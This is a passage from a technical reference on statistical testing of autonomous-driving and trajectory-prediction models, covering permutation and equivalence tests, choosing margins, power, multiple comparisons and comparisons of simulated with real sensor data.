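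Deliberately inserting faults would show more clearly whether a test works. Yoo used a tool to make 96 faulty versions of the program by inserting small errors, then checked whether the test detected them. Rehman and Izurieta did the same with networks that detect pneumonia in X-rays, and their tests found 85.71% of the inserted faults.

### What a violation means

If the transformation were harmless and the test well calibrated, the test would flag about 5% of comparisons as violations. The 61% rate for mirroring is far too high to be due to chance, but it has several possible explanations.

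YNet may not treat a scene and its mirror image alike, even though Mangalam and colleagues trained it on flipped and rotated copies of every scene. Such training encourages symmetry but does not guarantee it.

The variation between runs may also be unusually small. YNet produces its 20 end points by drawing 10,000 at random, sorting them into 19 clusters and using the cluster centres, plus one point calculated directly from its probability map. Each centre averages over about 500 draws, so it varies much less from run to run than a single draw would, and the directly calculated point should not vary at all. When the variation is this small, a tiny shift in the forecast is enough for a violation. In the invented example above, the new output had to be 0.33 m further away than average to count as a violation. If the standard deviation were 0.02 m, an extra 0.03 m would be enough.

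This could also explain why the long-term forecasts had fewer violations. They have more room to vary, and Mangalam and colleagues used a setting that spreads the long-term samples more widely. The lower rate therefore doesn't show that YNet is more robust over 30 seconds. For the same reason, a very erratic predictor can pass the test more easily than a consistent one, so violation rates are a poor way to rank predictors.

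With rescaling, the expected relation may be wrong. Mangalam and colleagues trained YNet on scenes scaled by a factor of 0.25. At 0.2, a pedestrian's steps cover 20% fewer pixels, so the same walk looks slower. They also trained YNet to reproduce positions blurred by a fixed 4 pixels. If that width applies after shrinking, it corresponds to 16 pixels of the original image at a factor of 0.25 but 20 pixels at 0.2. A network working exactly as trained would then give more spread-out forecasts for the smaller image, and the test would count this as a violation.

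None of these explanations implies that the transformed input is unrealistic. A mirrored campus could exist, and YNet was trained on mirrored scenes, yet most short-term comparisons still counted as violations. A tester who took violations as evidence that an input is unrealistic would wrongly reject the mirrored scenes.

### Weaknesses of the z-test

The z-test assumes that distances between runs follow a normal distribution. Distances cannot be negative and often have a long upper tail, so large values may be more common than under a normal distribution. Clustering can move the distances even further from normal. If YNet sometimes divides the same 10,000 points into different clusters, some pairs of runs will be close together and others far apart, with few in between.

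The 28 distances are not independent either, because they come from only eight runs. Each run appears in seven distances, so one odd run affects a quarter of them. In an extreme case, the distances vary only because some runs are more unusual than others. If that unusualness follows a normal distribution, the actual false alarm rate of a one-sided test is about 9% instead of 5%. This increase is far too small to explain a rate of 61%.

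All eight comparisons for a pedestrian use the same output for the transformed input. If that run is unusual, all eight distances will be large, so eight violations may be little more evidence than one. Rejecting a case when any of the eight comparisons is a violation also raises the false alarm rate. If the comparisons were independent, the rate would be 1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 34%. Because they share an output, it is between 34% and the 5% rate for a single comparison.

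Spieker and colleagues also found that the best p-value threshold depends on the setting. Raising the threshold improved agreement with the ADE-based tests for short-term forecasts but reduced it for long-term ones. They therefore recommend adjusting the threshold, but tuning it for agreement with those tests requires the true paths, which the criterion was meant to make unnecessary. A threshold tuned this way also no longer sets the false alarm rate.

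To measure the false alarm rate, one could apply the null test from the previous section, with an extra unperturbed run in place of the transformed output. If far more than 5% of these comparisons count as violations, the test is miscalibrated. Spieker and colleagues report no such control, so it is unclear how much of the 61% comes from mirroring.

### A permutation test for random output

A permutation test does not need to assume a normal distribution or independent pairs. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, describe one for language models, whose answers also vary from run to run. They draw the same number of answers to an original prompt and a changed one, then shuffle the answers between the two groups. An earlier version, *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models* (2024), instead shuffled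 the similarity scores between answers. The 2025 paper explains that this is not safe because the scores are correlated. The 28 distances have the same problem.

For a trajectory predictor, the tester can proceed as follows:

1. Run the predictor eight times on the original input and eight times on the perturbed input, with a new seed each time.
2. If the perturbation mirrored or rescaled the scene, convert the forecasts back, so that all distances are in the same units.
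3. Calculate the excess distance T from the average Wasserstein distances between runs:

$$T = \bar W_{OP} - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\bar W_{OO} + \bar W_{PP}\right)$$

4. Shuffle the labels "original" and "perturbed" among the 16 runs and recalculate T. Repeat this B times.
5. If b of the shuffled values are at least as large as the observed one, the p-value is (1 + b)/(1 + B).

Here W̄_OP is the average distance between an original and a perturbed run, W̄_OO is the average between two original runs, and W̄_PP is the average between two perturbed runs. If these averages are 1.5, 1.0 and 1.1 m, the excess distance is 0.45 m. If the perturbation has no effect, T averages zero. The tester should shuffle whole runs, not individual paths, because YNet chooses the 20 paths in a run together.

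The number of runs limits how small a permutation test's p-value can be. The Wasserstein Violation Criterion uses eight original runs and one transformed run. If the transformation had no effect, each of the nine would be equally likely to be the most unusual, so a permutation test could not give a p-value below 1/9 ≈ 0.11. The z-test can give smaller values only because it assumes a normal distribution. With four runs of each kind, there are 70 ways to label the runs as original or transformed. The smallest possible p-value is then 2/70 ≈ 0.03, because swapping the two groups leaves T unchanged. With eight of each, there are 12,870 labellings, which is ample.

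This test gives one p-value for each pedestrian. With 1,000 pedestrians, about 50 p-values would fall below 0.05 even if the perturbation had no effect. To judge the perturbation over a whole data set, the tester can average T within each scene and test the scene averages as in the previous section.

Running the predictor usually takes most of the computing time, and shuffling reuses existing runs. But *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) notes that statistical metamorphic testing of driving systems needs new data for every property. With this design, ten perturbations need 80 perturbed runs per pedestrian, plus the eight original runs.

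Rauba and colleagues also recommend control perturbations that should not change the output, to measure how often the test reports a change anyway. They asked language models a medical question and told them to answer in various roles, expecting medical roles to make no difference and roles such as a comedian or a child to change the answer. For the small model Gemma-2-9B, the test detected a change for three of the four medical roles and none of the four non-medical roles. The researchers attribute this result to the model, but their expectation about the roles could also be wrong, which makes such controls hard to interpret. Repeating the original prompt would be a safer control, since any change the test detected would have to be a false alarm.

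### Developments since 2025

Spieker, Lazaar and colleagues (2025) extend the approach to five relations in *Metamorphic Testing of Multimodal Human Trajectory Prediction*. Under some of these relations, the forecast should change, for example when the tester places an obstacle on the map. Such relations can expose a predictor that ignores its map, as the constant-velocity model does. Spieker and colleagues measure the change with the Wasserstein distance or the Hellinger distance, which compares the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same outcomes.

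Other researchers judge violations against a fixed distance instead of run-to-run variation. Valle, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots*, changed the instructions or surroundings of simulated robot arms in 9,320 pairs of tests. Under most of their metamorphic relations, a pair is a violation if the arm's path moves by more than a threshold. Thresholds of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 m gave violations in about 77%, 48% and 25% of pairs. They had set these thresholds at roughly the 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles of distances from a preliminary analysis, so rates near 80%, 50% and 20% were to be expected and are little evidence about the robots.

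A fixed distance is still useful if it comes from the task, such as the space between a car and the edge of its lane. A tester can require both a significant result from a permutation test and an excess distance large enough to matter on the road.

In *TrajRS*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) count safe forecasts instead of comparing distributions. They add random noise to a pedestrian's history many times and record how often the forecasts stay within a chosen distance of the true path. From a cautious estimate p of that share, they calculate a radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p), where σ is here the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. A smoothed version of the predictor is then guaranteed to remain safe under any perturbation smaller than R, meaning that its forecasts stay within the chosen distance for at least half of the noisy copies.

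They calculate the radius either for the best path alone or for nearly all the paths. When they required nearly all paths for one pedestrian to have an ADE of at most 2 m, Trajectron++ had a radius of 0.73 m, close to the maximum that 1,000 noisy copies allow. AgentFormer had no radius until they relaxed the limit to 3 m. The radius covers the whole history at once, so 0.73 m allows a shift of about 0.26 m in each of the pedestrian's eight recorded positions if nobody else's positions change. The guarantee holds for every perturbation within the radius, including ones that could never occur on the road.

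## What the p-value does and does not show

A tester can misread a high p-value as proof that a perturbation is valid, or a low one as proof that it is unrealistic. The first mistake is more dangerous because a tester can get a high p-value by collecting less data.

### High p-values

*The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016) lists six principles that the American Statistical Association adopted after consulting experts with widely differing views. One principle is that a fairly large p-value is not evidence for the null hypothesis, because many other hypotheses may fit the data equally well or better.

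In the running example, the mean change in FDE against the true path is 0.02 m, with a standard deviation of 0.40 m. Suppose the vehicles are independent and the tester finds the same mean and standard deviation at four sample sizes.

| Vehicles | Standard error | Test statistic | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.073 m | 0.27 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 0.040 m | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| 2,000 | 0.009 m | 2.24 | 0.025 |
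| 20,000 | 0.003 m | 7.07 | about 10⁻¹² |

The perturbation has the same 2 cm effect in every row. A team that accepts any perturbation with a p-value above 0.05 would accept this one after testing 100 vehicles and reject it after testing 2,000.

The test can also miss much larger effects. If the true mean change were 0.10 m, a test on 30 vehicles would miss it about 74% of the time, and a test on 100 vehicles about 30% of the time.

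*Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes the same mistake in medicine. One trial compared two treatments for internal bleeding in 100 patients, although a calculation had shown that it needed 1,800. It had only a 5% chance of detecting a worthwhile difference, no higher than the usual false alarm rate. The researchers concluded that the treatments were equally effective, even though the 95% confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

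Scientists who validate simulation models have made the same mistake. They often took "the model matches the measurements" as the null hypothesis and accepted the model if the test did not reject it. Robinson and Froese (2004) object in *Model validation using equivalence tests* that such a test is more likely to validate a model when the test has low power.

German transport companies had a similar problem with the sensors that count passengers boarding buses and trains. The companies share revenue according to these counts, so an industry recommendation limited a counter's systematic error to 1%. Inspectors compared automatic with manual counts using a t-test, and a counter passed if the difference was not significant. Siebert and Ellenberger (2018), in *Validation of automatic passenger counting*, show that this rule had two perverse effects:

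- **Accurate counters could fail.** In a case that the researchers constructed, a counter was wrong by one passenger in one measurement and by two passengers in each of two others, out of at least 1,000 passengers in total. The error was at most 0.5%, but the three errors were so similar that the t statistic was 5.
- **Inaccurate counters could pass.** The formula for the sample size ignored power, so a counter with an error of exactly 1% had about a 50% chance of approval. A counter whose errors varied more than expected had an even better chance.

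More noise also makes a perturbation more likely to pass. If the standard deviation in the running example were 0.80 m instead of 0.40 m, the p-value with 2,000 vehicles would rise from 0.025 to 0.26. A team could cause such an increase by accident, for example by forgetting to fix a random seed.

### Low p-values

With enough data, even a trivial effect gives a tiny p-value. The p-value of 10⁻¹² in the table comes from a mean change of 2 cm, which would rarely matter on the road. A p-value of 0.025 could come from a mean change of 17 cm across 30 vehicles or 6 mm across 20,000.

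Wasserstein and Lazar explain that a low p-value casts doubt on the null hypothesis or on the assumptions behind the calculation. In the running example, the p-value is 0.025 if the tester treats vehicles as independent, and it rises to 0.39 when the tester accounts for the clustering of vehicles in scenes.

Even a large and genuine effect does not show that an input is unrealistic, since real fog also makes forecasts worse.

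### SORBET's z-test

Pham and colleagues ran a z-test on their laser perturbations (z = −62.0, p < 0.001), but the p-value is hard to interpret because they don't state how many cases the test used or which quantity it compared.

Pham and colleagues don't give the sample size in the 2024 version of the study either. They report an "average z-score" of −62, which implies several tests, perhaps one per scan. They also name a benchmark by Sun, Zhang and colleagues as the source of the other noise, instead of the 2023 benchmark by Dong and colleagues.

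The size of the difference implied by z depends heavily on the sample size, which is missing. For two groups of N independent cases each, a given z corresponds to a difference of |z|√(2/N) standard deviations. The table shows the difference implied by z = −62 for three possible sample sizes.

| What the test counted as a case | Cases per group | Size of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Points in one scan | 100,000 | 0.28 standard deviations |
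| Scans in the KITTI test set | 3,769 | 1.43 standard deviations |
| All points in those scans | about 377 million | 0.005 standard deviations |

The largest of these differences is more than 300 times the smallest, so the same z could result from an obvious difference or a negligible one.

The meaning of the z-value also depends on which quantity the test compared, which is not stated. If both kinds of noise average zero in every direction, a z-test on the signed shifts should give a value near zero. A value of −62 would make sense if the test compared the sizes of the shifts, but that comparison needs no test, because SORBET moves each point by at most 2 cm in total, while Pham and colleagues put the shifts in previous studies at 5 cm along each axis. The null hypothesis of equal sizes was false by design, and adding more points would only have moved z further from zero.

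The z-score also can't show which perturbation is closer to real scanner error, because the test didn't involve that error. It would be −62 whether the real errors were about 1 cm, which would favour SORBET's noise, or about 5 cm, which would favour the earlier noise.

### Reporting the size of the effect

To avoid these misreadings, the tester should report the mean change in metres with a confidence interval. With 2,000 independent vehicles, the running example gives a change of 0.02 m with a 95% interval of 0.002 to 0.038 m. With 30 vehicles, the interval is −0.13 to 0.17 m. The second interval includes both zero and changes large enough to matter, and the p-value of 0.79 does not show this range.

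In a later letter, *Confidence intervals illuminate absence of evidence*, Altman and Bland (2004) use intervals this way to criticise a study of adenoid removal in children. The study concluded that the operation does not prevent ear infections, although its 95% interval was compatible with an 18% absolute reduction in risk.

Researchers in many fields divide the mean change by a standard deviation to get a standardised effect size. In the running example, this is 0.02/0.40 = 0.05 with the standard deviation of the changes, but 0.02/1.50 ≈ 0.013 with the standard deviation of the errors. A mean change reported in metres avoids this ambiguity, and an engineer can compare it with the width of a lane.

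### Testing for equivalence

To show that a change is small, the tester needs a test whose null hypothesis is that the change is large. The usual method is two one-sided tests, which statisticians developed to compare drugs and Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains for other researchers. The tester first chooses a margin δ, the smallest mean change that would matter, and then calculates

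$$t_L = \frac{\bar d + \delta}{s_d/\sqrt{n}} \qquad\qquad t_U = \frac{\bar d - \delta}{s_d/\sqrt{n}}$$

where d̄ is the mean change, s_d is the standard deviation of the changes and n is the number of independent units. A large positive t_L rules out a fall in error of δ or more, and a large negative t_U rules out a rise of δ or more. If both are significant at the 5% level, the tester concludes that the mean change is smaller than the margin.

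With 100 vehicles and a margin of 0.10 m, t_L is 0.12/0.04 = 3.0 and t_U is −0.08/0.04 = −2.0. The one-sided p-values are 0.002 and 0.024. Both tests have to succeed, so the tester reports the larger p-value, 0.024.

The two one-sided tests both succeed exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −δ and δ, so checking the interval is enough. The interval is 90%, not 95%, because each test allows a 5% error at its own end.

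| Vehicles | p-value for a difference | 90% interval | p-value for equivalence | Conclusion with a 0.10 m margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.79 | −0.10 to 0.14 m | 0.14 | Inconclusive |
| 100 | 0.62 | −0.05 to 0.09 m | 0.024 | Equivalent |
| 2,000 | 0.025 | 0.005 to 0.035 m | < 0.001 | Equivalent, but not zero |
| 20,000 | about 10⁻¹² | 0.015 to 0.025 m | < 0.001 | Equivalent, but not zero |

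A team can no longer pass by using less data. With 30 vehicles, the interval is about 0.25 m wide, so it cannot fit into the 0.20 m between the two margins, whatever the mean. Robinson and Froese write that equivalence tests move the burden of proof back onto the model. In a perturbation test, that burden falls on the person who claims that the errors match.

A change can be both significantly different from zero and significantly smaller than the margin. The tutorial *Three-Sided Testing to Establish Practical Significance* notes that this often happens in large data sets. In *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026), researchers compared listeners' ratings of two AI systems that adjust sound. The 90% interval for the difference, 0.002 to 0.229 points on a five-point scale, excluded zero but lay within their margin of 0.25, so they concluded that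 the systems were equivalent.

A minimum-effect test is the reverse of an equivalence test, so a significant result shows that a change is larger than the margin. A tester who wants to report that a perturbation causes a meaningful loss of accuracy should use this test, because a loss can differ significantly from zero and still be too small to matter.

The running example still passes when the tester allows for clustering. With 100 scenes of 20 vehicles, the 90% interval is about −0.02 to 0.06 m.

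The conclusion of an equivalence test, like that of a difference test, depends on the reference. Accepting a perturbation only if errors on the perturbed inputs are equivalent to those on unperturbed inputs would repeat the circularity described earlier, so a tester who wants evidence of realism should compare with real degraded data.

Comparing with real data usually takes more cases because the tester can't pair the errors. In the invented fog example, the mean FDE was 1.90 m under artificial fog and 1.92 m under real fog. Suppose each set contains errors from 2,000 independent vehicles, with a standard deviation of 1.50 m. The 90% interval for the difference is then −0.098 to 0.058 m, which barely fits within the margin, whereas 100 vehicles were enough when the errors were paired.

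### Choosing the margin

*What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (2026), a paper about simulating people with language models, recommends setting the margin in advance, based on the intended use and in the units of the quantity compared. For forecast errors, the tester can start from repeat measurements or road geometry.

Repeated measurements of the same still scenes show how much the mean error varies when nothing important has changed. A margin smaller than this variation would be unreasonably strict. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026), which compares two methods of reading information from inside language models, sets its margin at 0.03, twice a measured tolerance of 0.015.

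The obstacle count from the detector PointRCNN varied by up to seven between identical runs, so the same rule would give a margin of 14. Pham and colleagues changed the count by 17 by removing single points, which is outside this margin but only about 0.1% of the 13,047 obstacles that PointRCNN detected. A margin based on repeat runs can therefore be far stricter than road safety requires.

The 2025 version of SORBET uses lane geometry to judge how large a forecast error must be to matter. It assumes a car 1.73 m wide in the middle of a 3.6 m lane, which leaves 0.935 m on each side. Pham and colleagues treat a forecast displacement larger than this as likely to affect the vehicle's planning.

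That limit applies to a single forecast, so it is far too large a margin for the mean. If half of the forecasts moved sideways by 1.8 m and the rest did not move, the mean displacement would be 0.9 m, just within the limit, even though half of the cars would appear to leave their lane. A tester could instead limit the share of forecasts that move sideways by more than 0.935 m. For the mean, a team might let sensor noise use up a tenth of the free space, which gives about 0.09 m. This is close to the 0.10 m used here, but the choice of a tenth is a judgement.

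One objection is that equivalence margins are arbitrary and can determine the result. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared ten pairs of language-model designs by their loss, a measure of prediction error. Five pairs were equivalent at a margin of 0.02, and all ten were at 0.03. A researcher who chose the margin after seeing the data could have reported either result.

But a team that treats a non-significant difference test as a pass also uses an implicit margin, set by its sample size and noise. In the running example, the test becomes significant when the mean change exceeds about 0.018 m with 2,000 vehicles, or about 0.15 m with 30 vehicles. An explicit margin is still a judgement, but other engineers can see it and argue about it.

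Testers can also limit the arbitrariness:

- **Report several margins.** *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) has a main margin of 5 percentage points and also gives results for 3 and 7.
- **Report the smallest margin that would pass.** This is the end of the 90% interval that lies further from zero. In the running example, it is 0.14 m with 30 vehicles, 0.09 m with 100 and 0.035 m with 2,000. Readers can then apply their own limit.
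- **Include a case that should fail.** The language-model comparison had a control design whose loss differed from that of the best design in the group, with a 90% interval of −0.041 to −0.025. This control fails with a margin of 0.03 but would pass with 0.05, the most generous margin the researchers tried. That is a good reason to reject 0.05. For a driving test, the control could be a perturbation that engineers already know to be too strong.

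### Planning the number of cases

The tester should calculate power before collecting the data. If the true mean change is zero, an equivalence test has an 80% chance of success with roughly

$$n \approx 8.6\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

independent cases, where σ is the standard deviation of the changes. For σ = 0.40 m and a margin of 0.10 m, this is about 140 vehicles, or nearly 50 scenes of 20 vehicles with the clustering in the running example. Halving the margin to 0.05 m raises the number to about 550 independent vehicles.

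A small true change also increases the number of cases needed. If the perturbation adds 0.02 m, the test needs about 165 independent vehicles with the 0.10 m margin and about 1,100 with the 0.05 m margin. Planning for a change of exactly zero can therefore make the sample too small when the margin is tight.

Testers can check the whole procedure by running it on cases that should pass. *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design* (2026) describes an equivalence test for factory simulations written by AI agents. The test allows differences of 5% in throughput and 15% in waiting times, uses 100 runs of each simulation, and is calibrated so that a correct simulation passes at least 95% of the time. A tester of driving software could similarly compare repeated recordings of the same real conditions and check that they usually pass.

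Calculating power afterwards from the observed effect is not a substitute, because it only restates the p-value. For example, a result with p exactly 0.05 always has an "observed power" of about 50%. Siebert and Ellenberger cite Hoenig and Heisey, who call this approach flawed. The tester should instead calculate power for the smallest change that matters.

If each data set is too small, the tester can combine the results. Altman and Bland describe 24 trials of drugs that dissolve blood clots after a heart attack. Only five trials had a significant result, but all 24 together showed a 22% reduction in deaths. Similarly, several small driving data sets could each give a non-significant result for a perturbation that is harmful in all of them.

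### Equivalence beyond the mean

A perturbation can pass an equivalence test on the mean error and still cause severe failures. Suppose it adds 10 m to the forecast errors for 10 of 2,000 independent vehicles, while the error changes for the other vehicles average zero with a standard deviation of 0.40 m. The mean error rises by 0.05 m, with a 90% interval of about 0.02 to 0.08 m. The perturbation passes an equivalence test with a margin of 0.10 m because the whole interval lies within that margin.

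The tester can catch such failures by comparing the share of forecasts that miss by more than a fixed distance, such as 5 m. If the ten vehicles are the only ones to cross that limit, the share rises by 0.5 percentage points, with an approximate 90% interval of 0.2 to 0.8. A test with a margin of 0.1 percentage points would detect the problem.

Tests of rare failures need a lot of data. If no new failure occurs among n independent vehicles, the tester can be 95% confident that the true rate of new failures is below about 3/n. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 vehicles with no new failures. The tester can also compare high percentiles of the error, using a cluster bootstrap to compute the confidence interval.

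Other fields have also extended equivalence tests beyond the mean. *Equivalence testing for functional data* (2014) compares devices that measure lung function and adds a test for equal spread, because equal means may not be enough. Robinson, Duursma and Marshall's test in *A regression-based equivalence test for model validation* also checks whether individual predictions match the observations, so it can detect a model that is right on average but wrong in individual cases.

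*What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* warns that changes can also cancel out between groups. If a perturbation lowers the error for nearby cars by 0.15 m and raises it by the same amount for an equal number of distant cars, the overall change is zero. A tester who expects an effect to depend on distance should test each group separately, with enough vehicles in both.

Rank-based equivalence tests miss rare failures, as rank-based difference tests do. *Efficient Transformer-Inspired Variants of Physics-Informed Deep Operator Networks* (2025) uses a Wilcoxon version of the two one-sided tests to compare the errors of neural networks. This version tests the median change, which ten failures among 2,000 vehicles would barely affect.

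### Correcting for many tests

Pham and colleagues ran SORBET's 15 perturbations on five detectors, for a total of 75 comparisons. If a tester ran a significance test on each at the 0.05 level and no perturbation had any effect, about four results would be significant by chance. If the tests were independent, the probability of at least one false alarm would be 98%.

With Holm's correction, the smallest of the 75 p-values has to be below 0.05/75 ≈ 0.0007 for any result to be significant. This stricter threshold makes sense when a significant result is a discovery, because it makes discoveries harder, but it makes passing easier when a non-significant result counts as a pass.

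In the running example, p = 0.025 is significant for a single test but would not be as the smallest of 75 p-values, so the perturbation would pass. The stricter threshold for 75 tests also cuts the test's power to detect a true mean change of 0.02 m from 61% to about 12%. A team could add irrelevant perturbations to its list to help the others pass.

Equivalence tests remove this incentive, because a perturbation passes only if the test rejects the null hypothesis. At a threshold of 0.0007, the interval for 100 vehicles widens to about −0.11 to 0.15 m, and the perturbation no longer passes. With 2,000 vehicles, the interval is about −0.01 to 0.05 m, so the perturbation still passes.

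Whether a team needs to correct for multiple tests depends on what it claims. A team that runs 75 equivalence tests and lists the perturbations that passed should correct for all 75, since some may have passed by luck. A team that claims only that all 75 changes are within the margin needs no correction. If even one change is too large, the team makes a false claim only if the test for that change passes by mistake, which happens at most 5% of the time. But the joint claim takes a lot of data, because 75 independent tests with 80% power would almost never all pass.

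In both cases, the report should list every comparison, including those for perturbations the team tried and dropped. Wasserstein and Lazar call for researchers to disclose how many hypotheses they explored and all the p-values they computed.

### The case for keeping p-values

The American Statistical Association's statement on p-values says that scientific and policy decisions should not depend only on whether a p-value passes a threshold. It mentions confidence intervals and Bayesian methods as possible supplements or replacements, but it does not call for abandoning p-values. Some critics do, and the journal *Basic and Applied Social Psychology* has banned them. Several statisticians defended p-values in comments published with the statement, including Yoav Benjamini in "It's not the p-values' fault" and Philip Stark in "The value of p-values".

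In *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, a chapter of his online textbook, Lakens defends significance tests by noting that many criticisms of them apply to a null hypothesis of exactly zero effect, which is often false before anyone collects data. He recommends replacing this null with a range of effects, as equivalence and minimum-effect tests do.

That defence fits perturbation testing well. A deliberate change to the input will nearly always have some effect on the errors, so an engineer learns little from rejecting the hypothesis of exactly zero effect. A p-value can help answer the useful question of whether the effect exceeds 0.10 m.

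The p-value is not the probability that an input is realistic, whichever null hypothesis is chosen. That probability also depends on how often realistic and unrealistic perturbations give the same test result. To measure those rates, the tester needs perturbations already shown by other means to be realistic or unrealistic.

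## Checking realism against real data and human judgement

Testers can look for evidence of realism in real recordings, human judgement and measurements of the sensor data. Much of this evidence comes from researchers who validate driving simulators, because they also need to know whether software responds to artificial inputs as it does to real ones.

### Steering errors on simulated and real images

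Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2019), in *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, asked whether simulated camera images can replace real ones in tests of networks that steer a car. They tested two networks, Autumn and Chauffeur, and added a third, Komanda, in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (2021). The comparison had four steps:

1. They generated 100 random scenes in a commercial simulator, using only conditions that appeared in a real test drive of 5,614 images, such as sunny weather.
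2. For each simulated sequence, they searched the real drive for the stretch with the most similar steering angles. They accepted a match if the angles differed by at most 2.5° on average, which gave 92 pairs.
3. They ran each network on both sequences and calculated its mean absolute steering error.
4. They called the results consistent if the two errors differed by at most 2.5°.

The table gives the results of the 2021 study.

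| Network | Mean error on the whole real drive | Average gap between real and simulated error | Consistent pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 0.85° | 0.68° | 88 of 92 |
| Komanda | 0.98° | 0.58° | 89 of 92 |
| Chauffeur | 1.38° | 2.00° | 61 of 92 |

Ul Haq and colleagues' criterion is too generous to support their conclusion that simulated images are a reliable alternative to real ones. The 2.5° limit is larger than any of the networks' errors on real images, so Autumn's error could almost quadruple, from 0.85° to 3.35°, and the results would still count as consistent. The limit for matching sequences is also wide. The researchers treat steering angles above 3° as a sign of a real curve, so a slight bend could match a straight road.

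Chauffeur's error was larger on the simulated images in all 31 of its inconsistent pairs. The researchers suspect that it relied too heavily on the texture of real images. Its error exceeded 5° on several simulated sequences, while the other two networks stayed below 2.5°. A tester would therefore judge the same images differently depending on which network they used.

The networks also barely use colour. Converting the real images to grey changed the steering angles by no more than 0.006° on average, so a simulator could render every scene in grey and still pass.

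Similar steering errors do not guarantee similar driving either. In the 2019 study, Ul Haq and colleagues also let the networks steer a simulated car through 50 scenes, so that each command changed the next image. In 22 scenes with Autumn and 17 with Chauffeur, the network's average error on prepared images was below 2.5°, but the car strayed about a metre or more from the centre of its lane. Small errors in the same direction had added up until the car was far off course.

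### A small car and its simulated copy

In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) directly compared real and simulated driving. They used a 1:16 scale car on an 11 m track and built a simulated copy of both. They trained three networks to keep the car on the track, with separate versions for the real and the simulated car, and let each version drive 50 laps.

Three quantities were compared using the Mann-Whitney test and Cohen's d, a standardised effect size. One was the network's uncertainty, which is the variance of its predictions when random parts of the network are switched off.

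| Quantity | Result for all three networks | Size of the difference (DAVE-2, Chauffeur, Epoch) |
|---|---|---|
| Steering angle | p > 0.05, power above 0.8 | Not significant |
| Sideways position on the track | p < 0.05 | Small, large, negligible |
| Uncertainty | p < 0.05 | Negligible, small, large |

The researchers point out that if they had measured only steering angles, they would have concluded that simulation results transfer well to the real car. But the real car took a less smooth path, with sharper and more frequent corrections. They suggest that this may be due to noisier images and the delay between a steering command and the wheels moving. Agreement on one output is therefore weak evidence of agreement on the others, and a tester should compare every output that matters for safety.

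The power analysis makes the steering result more informative than a high p-value alone. But Stocco and colleagues do not state what size of difference the test had a power of 0.8 to detect, so readers can't tell whether it would have missed a difference of 1° or 5°. An equivalence test with a stated margin would have resolved this.

The significant results also need careful interpretation. With 50 laps in each group, a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, the usual upper limit for "negligible", would give a p-value of about 0.3. The tests probably counted individual video frames as separate cases. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so the p-values are likely too small.

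Two features of the design limit the conclusions further. Each network was trained on images of its own environment, so similar steering was to be expected, and the study does not show how one network would react to both kinds of image. The real car also had no position sensor, so the researchers estimated its position from camera images using another neural network, whose average error was 2.3 cm on a track 52 cm wide. Errors in this estimate may explain some of the difference in position.

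A second experiment added 19 kinds of image corruption, each at five strengths, to the live camera images of both cars. The table shows how often a car left the track and did not return.

| Corruption | Simulated car | Real car |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 39 of 60 laps | 41 of 60 laps |
| Blur | 36 of 75 | 57 of 75 |
| Artificial fog, frost, snow and rain | 50 of 60 | 49 of 60 |
| Changed brightness, contrast or saturation | 21 of 45 | 36 of 45 |
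| Reduced image quality | 6 of 45 | 8 of 45 |

Testing the brightness changes only in simulation would have underestimated their effect on the real car. The totals for artificial weather match closely, but individual laps can still differ. Across all corruptions, the failure was equally severe in simulation and on the real car in only 165 of 285 combinations (58%). Each combination ran for a single lap, so some mismatches may be ordinary variation between laps.

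### Significance tests on real and simulated scenes

Fokkinga, te Hofsté and colleagues, in *The validation of simulation for testing deep learning-based object recognition*, come close to the realism check described in this reference. They ran significance tests on detection scores from KITTI recordings and from Virtual KITTI 2, which recreates five KITTI drives frame by frame. They scored the detector YOLOv8 from 0 to 1 in every frame and used a threshold of 0.025. These are the results for the larger of the two versions they tested:

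| Scene | Real score | Simulated score | Unpaired t-test | Paired t-test | Kolmogorov-Smirnov |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowded urban area | 0.75 | 0.63 | p < 0.001 | p < 0.001 | p < 0.001 |
| Urban road and busy junction | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.484 | 0.014 | 0.525 |
| Busy junction, camera mostly still | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.224 | 0.031 | 0.330 |
| Forest road | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.145 | < 0.001 | 0.054 |
| Highway | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.004 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |

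The paired test found a significant difference in four scenes, while each of the other tests did so in only two. On the urban road, the paired test rejected equality even though both scores round to 0.50. A difference of less than 0.01 is unlikely to matter, so an equivalence test would again have been more useful. Frames from one drive are also not independent, which makes all the p-values too small.

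Part of the difference came from the labels. In the crowded scene, people had labelled 2,898 vehicles in the real frames, while the simulator had automatically labelled 5,327 in the simulated ones. The detector appeared to report 3,028 false objects in the real frames and 913 in the simulated frames. Fokkinga and colleagues looked at the images and found that many of the "false" objects were real, partly hidden cars that nobody had labelled. In the simulation, many of the cars the detector "missed" were so well hidden that people could hardly see them either. Testers should therefore apply the same labelling rules to both data sets before comparing scores.

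### Artificial and real bad weather

The same researchers filmed a Dutch road junction in different conditions and rebuilt it in a game engine. To imitate rain, they adjusted the reflections from the wet road until they resembled those in the video. The larger detector's scores were:

| Condition | Real score | Simulated score |
|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Daylight and rain | 0.79 | 0.72 |
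| Night | 0.76 | 0.56 |
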